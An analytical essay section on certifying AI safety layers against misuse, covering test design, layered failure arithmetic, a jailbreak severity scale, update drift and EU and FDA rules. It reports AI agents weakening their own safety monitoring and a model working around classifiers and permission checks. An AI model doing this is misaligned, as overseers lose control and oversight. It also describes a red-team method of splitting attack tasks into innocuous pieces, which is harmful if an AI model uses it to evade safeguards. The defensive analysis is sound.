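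The factory chimney from the first section is a better parallel for that growth in ability, which neither of the other parallels fits. If a factory starts making a new product, its smoke may contain new poisons that the old scrubber can't remove. The owner then has to choose a new scrubber because of a change inside the factory, even if nobody outside has done anything.

The factory owner also knows when the change is coming. In April 1915 the British had to respond after the gas had arrived. An AI developer can measure a new model's abilities before release, use broader safeguards, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and delay the launch if they aren't ready. Testing for new jailbreaks before release needn't take long, since each of Mitra's searches took about four hours. Testing can't find every jailbreak, because attackers can keep searching for as long as the model is in use.

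Even the factory is a poor model for AI agents that can change the software around them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work, whereas a wearer's lungs cannot weaken a mask.

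## Can a safety layer be certified separately from the model?

A laboratory can certify how a safety layer performs on a fixed set of inputs. If the layer is a guard model that reads only requests, the result applies whichever model answers them. But a certificate that a whole product is hard to misuse has to cover one model with one set of layers, because the parts affect each other. Certifying the whole product costs more and takes longer, and developers now replace models so often that the certificate could easily arrive after the model it covers has been replaced.

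### Approving a layer for any model

Component approval needs far fewer tests than approving every pair. Suppose ten models could each use any of five guard models. Testing each part once takes 15 tests, while testing every pair takes 50. Each time a guard model is improved, component approval requires one new test, while pair approval requires ten.

Separate certification also suits the pace of releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 12 weeks later, on 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, just under 10 weeks after that. If approving a model and its layers together took three months, the certificates for the first two versions would each have arrived after the next version was out. Slow approval could even make a product less safe, because a company that discovered a bypass would have to choose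 between keeping an approved classifier with a known flaw and using a repaired one without approval.

Separate certification works best for a safety layer whose task doesn't depend on the model. Kim and colleagues describe robot safety filters that enforce limits on joint movement and force. Engineers understand these limits fairly well, and a filter can cap the force of a robot's arm whichever AI model planned the movement. But the filter relies on an accurate mathematical description of how the robot moves, so a certificate would probably cover only one type of arm.

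Developers already informally reuse evidence about components. When Anthropic assessed its safeguards in May 2025, it drew on large-scale red-teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers and on tests of the system it was about to release. Reusing older results is sensible as long as the developer also tests the new system. Old results can show where a classifier is likely to be weak, but a retrained classifier may have weaknesses that its predecessor lacked.

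### Approving one model with its layers

The case for testing everything together is that changing one part can disrupt another that hasn't changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Two others use that estimate, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and the other to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the alarm system's output to help allocate beds.

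The first vendor then releases an update that makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may be working outside the range its vendor tested. It could miss patients who are getting worse, even though the scores are more accurate and the alarm software hasn't changed. A frozen probe on an updated model has the same problem.

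The system prompt, one of the simplest safety layers, also seems to affect each model differently. Anthropic sent harmful requests to several models without a system prompt and again through claude.ai, which adds one. The table gives the share of answers that helped with the harm.

| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 11-fold |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 7-fold |
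| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 4-fold |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.5-fold |

Anthropic graded these answers strictly and ran the tests without its production classifiers. The system prompts may also have differed between models, which could explain part of the variation. Still, the 11-fold reduction on Fable 5.1 doesn't guarantee the same reduction on Opus 5. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 without a system prompt, but the two were almost equal with their system prompts, and only the second comparison would matter to a claude.ai user.

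A test of the whole product also includes the fallback. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a reading of the Fable 5.1 system card, the software commentator paddo (2026) points out that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A certificate for the classifier alone could be accurate and still not cover the model that helped the attacker. Testing only the base model is the opposite mistake. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes this point about ability scores, since a score without the classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use.

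*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives another example of how components that work well individually can form a bad system. A router that chooses between a cheap model and a strong one may be accurate on average and still send the most dangerous cases to the cheap one. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but it is consistent with RouteGuard's results, which depended heavily on the choice of router.

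### Three layers with a shared weakness

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 4% of attacks defeat all three layers for the same reason, perhaps because they are in a language that was rare in everybody's training data. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss 6.25% of the other 96%:

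0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10

If those other misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three layers is:

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625³ = 0.0402

The total is about 4%, forty times the first figure. Replacing one layer hardly changes the total unless the new layer catches some of the attacks that defeat the other two.

| Situation | Attacks that get through, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
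| Independent failures | 100 |
| Shared weakness to 4% of attacks | 4,023 |
| Shared weakness, and a new layer that halves one layer's other misses | 4,012 |
| Shared weakness, and a new layer that catches half of the shared 4% | 2,023 |

In a component test, the new layer in the third row would have a miss rate of about 7%, down from 10%, and the one in the last row would have a miss rate of 8%. A buyer who compared only the two certificates would wrongly choose the layer in the third row.

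Testing each layer separately can't distinguish the first row from the second, because every layer misses 10% in both. Sending 100 attacks through all three layers together usually can. If the layers fail independently, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 gets through, compared with under 2% if they have the shared weakness.

Real attackers would make the shared weakness worse than it appears from these numbers. The 4% is a share of the tester's attacks, but an attacker who learns which kind of attack works can use only that kind from then on.

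### What a certificate would have to include

The table lists what a buyer or regulator would need to know. The last column shows what Anthropic has published about Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks.

| Item | Why it matters | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, and the rules on what to block | Testers can't count failures without them | Four categories of use, with examples |
| Model version, system prompt and fallback | The same layer can perform differently with other parts | Fable 5.1, usually with Opus 4.8 as the fallback |
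| Threshold | A small shift in scores can multiply false alarms | Described as a wide safety margin |
| Test attacks and effort | A result means little without the effort behind it | Hours or numbers of prompts for outside testers, and a call limit for an automated attacker |
| False-positive rate | A layer can catch everything by blocking everything | Lower than Fable 5's at launch, higher than Opus 5's |
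| Expiry date | Attackers keep working after the test | None |
| Changes that void it | Developers alter products constantly | None |

The last two rows are blank because a system card is a report on tests, not a certificate. Anthropic publishes a new card with each version, which partly serves the same purpose.

A false-positive rate also needs a unit, because a classifier that looks almost harmless when measured per request might still interrupt many long tasks. If a classifier wrongly stops 0.1% of steps, each independently, an AI agent on a 200-step task has an 18% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

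At a minimum, a new base model, a retrained classifier, a new threshold or a different fallback should void a certificate. These changes needn't all require the same retest. After a threshold change, a tester could reuse the stored scores and recount how many fall on each side of the new threshold. After a base model change, the tester would need to run new attacks.

The certifier should also publish the pass mark before testing starts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the latest model does not reach the higher level of biological risk, but complains that nobody knows what result would have changed the company's decision. The complaint is about the model's abilities, though it would apply equally to a safeguard.

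### Why test attacks promise less than test gases

The reaction between phosgene and the soda lime in a gas mask canister doesn't change over time, and an enemy can't alter phosgene to get through without turning it into a different gas. However, a person whose request is blocked by a safety layer can reword it until it gets through and still receive the same harmful answer. Armies did change gases, but that required new chemistry and new factories, while rewording a request takes minutes.

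A few test gases can also represent whole families of chemicals, but attacks on AI models don't fall into families as reliably. For example, Sangfor's guard model learned little about attacks disguised as mathematics from five updates on other threats.

Publishing the test attacks also lets a developer train a classifier on them and pass the test without making the classifier any better at stopping new attacks. A gas mask maker could likewise design a canister around the test gases, but the canister would still protect wearers from those gases, which are among the ones they are likely to meet.

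A certificate for an AI safety layer should state the testers' skill, time and tools, and whether they could see when the classifier blocked them. Even this evidence soon becomes outdated. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, and ten attackers working eight hours each would exceed that in a day.

Testing with many prompts can also give false confidence. 10a Labs, another testing company, sent more than 6,700 prompts to Fable 5.1 and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. This puts the true success rate below about 0.045%, with 95% confidence, only if the prompts were a random sample of future attacks. They were not a random sample, because future attackers will choose their prompts after seeing what fails.

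A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. To find new weaknesses, a certifier could fix the attacker's budget and leave the choice of attacks open. Automated attackers make this repeatable. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Fable 5.1 with one it had trained on many red-teaming strategies. In conversations about 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

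### How Anthropic retested Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 had a more capable base model than Fable 5. Without safeguards, it wrote fully working exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox trials, up from 88.4% for Fable 5. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model was stronger. It kept the two-stage design, retested the cyber safeguards, and carried over the biology safeguards from Fable 5.

The main internal test again used the automated attacker that Fable 5 had faced, but Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and switched to a newer model for catching attackers that cheat on the task. The old scores were no longer comparable, so the company reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 along with Fable 5.1. This was good practice, because otherwise a change in the test could have looked like a change in the safeguards. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

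Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted work, because the model had found a vulnerability and fixed it. In the other ten, the testers had split the attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. Six of these produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a second, weaker model, which usually put the pieces together.

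Splitting up a task exploits a weakness shared by the base model's safety training and the classifiers. Both judge only the content they are given, and every piece was acceptable under Anthropic's rules. A better classifier of the same kind would probably not help much. A layer that looks for patterns across many conversations might, although it wouldn't have access to what the attacker does with another company's model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. This may be right, but Trajectory Labs would have had to repeat the four attacks without Fable 5.1 to show it.

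The rules on what to block had also changed. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, but its classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June would probably be allowed now, if they were working from source code. A classifier can record fewer failures because its developer shortened the list of things it should block, so a certificate that left out the rules would be misleading.

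A certificate against misuse would not cover some failures. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, together with others in which the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off, made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The outside tests described above measured what attackers could get from the model, so they would not have revealed this behavior.

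### How severe is a jailbreak?

No classifier stops every attack, so certification needs a standard for which failures are tolerable. On 30 June 2026, after the dispute over the Amazon bypass, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It then published a fuller draft.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
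| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

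The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

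A jailbreak's level depends on the date. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The level could also rise if the same technique worked on a more capable model. Nobody could therefore assign a level to a classifier alone, because the level applies to a jailbreak on a particular model at a particular time.

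The scale would probably not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic's account of the bypass implies no capability gain, and therefore level 0, while the officials' account implies a high score. But it would have shown that the two sides disagreed about a single criterion, which a neutral tester could have checked by giving the same tasks to other models.

Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical (level 4) jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This doesn't rule out jailbreaks at levels 1 to 3. A universal jailbreak that a trusted tester kept secret would score zero for discoverability and might fall short of critical for that reason. A certificate that ruled out everything above level 1 or 2 would be a much stronger guarantee.

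### How much did an update change?

A developer who updates a certified system needs a quick way to tell whether it still behaves as it did in the tests. Abbas and colleagues propose running the same requests through the old and new versions and counting how many have a different outcome, such as a refusal instead of an answer:

drift = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

Suppose a system refuses 50 of 1,000 stored requests. After an update it still refuses 50, but 15 of these are requests it used to answer, and it now answers 15 that it used to refuse. The refusal rate is 5% both times, while the drift is 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%. If the 15 newly answered requests are dangerous, the update has caused a serious failure that the refusal rate doesn't show. In the worst update that Shire and Kim tested, the rise in false positives alone implies a drift of at least 14% on harmless prompts.

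Drift isn't necessarily bad, because an update may correct old mistakes. It gives the developer a short list of requests to inspect, 30 in this example. But drift doesn't measure changes in the content of an answer. If the old model answered a chemistry question vaguely and the new one gives a working recipe, the outcome is "answer" both times and the drift is zero. This matters a great deal when a more capable model replaces a weaker one, so Abbas and colleagues want developers to score the answers too, and to test a fresh set of requests as well as the stored one.

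A certificate could require a full retest if drift exceeds a set threshold, but low drift alone wouldn't justify skipping one. If outcomes change on 5 of 1,000 requests, drift is 0.5%, and all five could be requests for help with a weapon.

### When the law requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest product rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as medical devices. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under a deal EU legislators reached in May 2026, these rules apply from late 2027 or 2028.

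Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* page describes an exception for systems that continue to learn, which covers changes the provider planned and documented beforehand. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. After such a change, the Act treats the product as a new AI system. Approval therefore applies to the whole system, as it does for an American respirator.

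The Act leaves it unclear whether some common updates count as substantial modifications. CERRE describes a company whose software ranks job applicants. In one version, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated it. In another version, the company's own staff lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the system's risks, much as moving a classifier's threshold does.

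Providers have a reason to make the first assessment broad. A provider that tests several thresholds and submits a plan for checking new base models pays more at the start but may avoid a new assessment with every update. The saving depends on regulators accepting the plan, and a plan vague enough to cover every future model would provide little assurance.

General-purpose chat systems fit this scheme badly. Most are not high-risk products, so they have no initial assessment to compare an updated version with. If another company builds a recruiting tool on one, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. It then depends on a base model and safety layers that somebody else may replace.

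US medical device law has a more developed process for planning changes in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and the expected risks and benefits. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application.

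A similar plan could work well for a safety classifier. It might let a developer retrain the classifier for a new threat if the false-positive rate on stored requests stays below an agreed limit and detection of older threats doesn't fall. Sangfor already applies a rule like this before it deploys a new guard. Terms for replacing the base model would be much harder to agree in advance, because nobody yet knows what the next model will be able to do. Even a modest plan has to cover more than the part that is changing. Such a plan covered the risk-score update in CERRE's hospital, but the update could still have disrupted the alarms on the ward.
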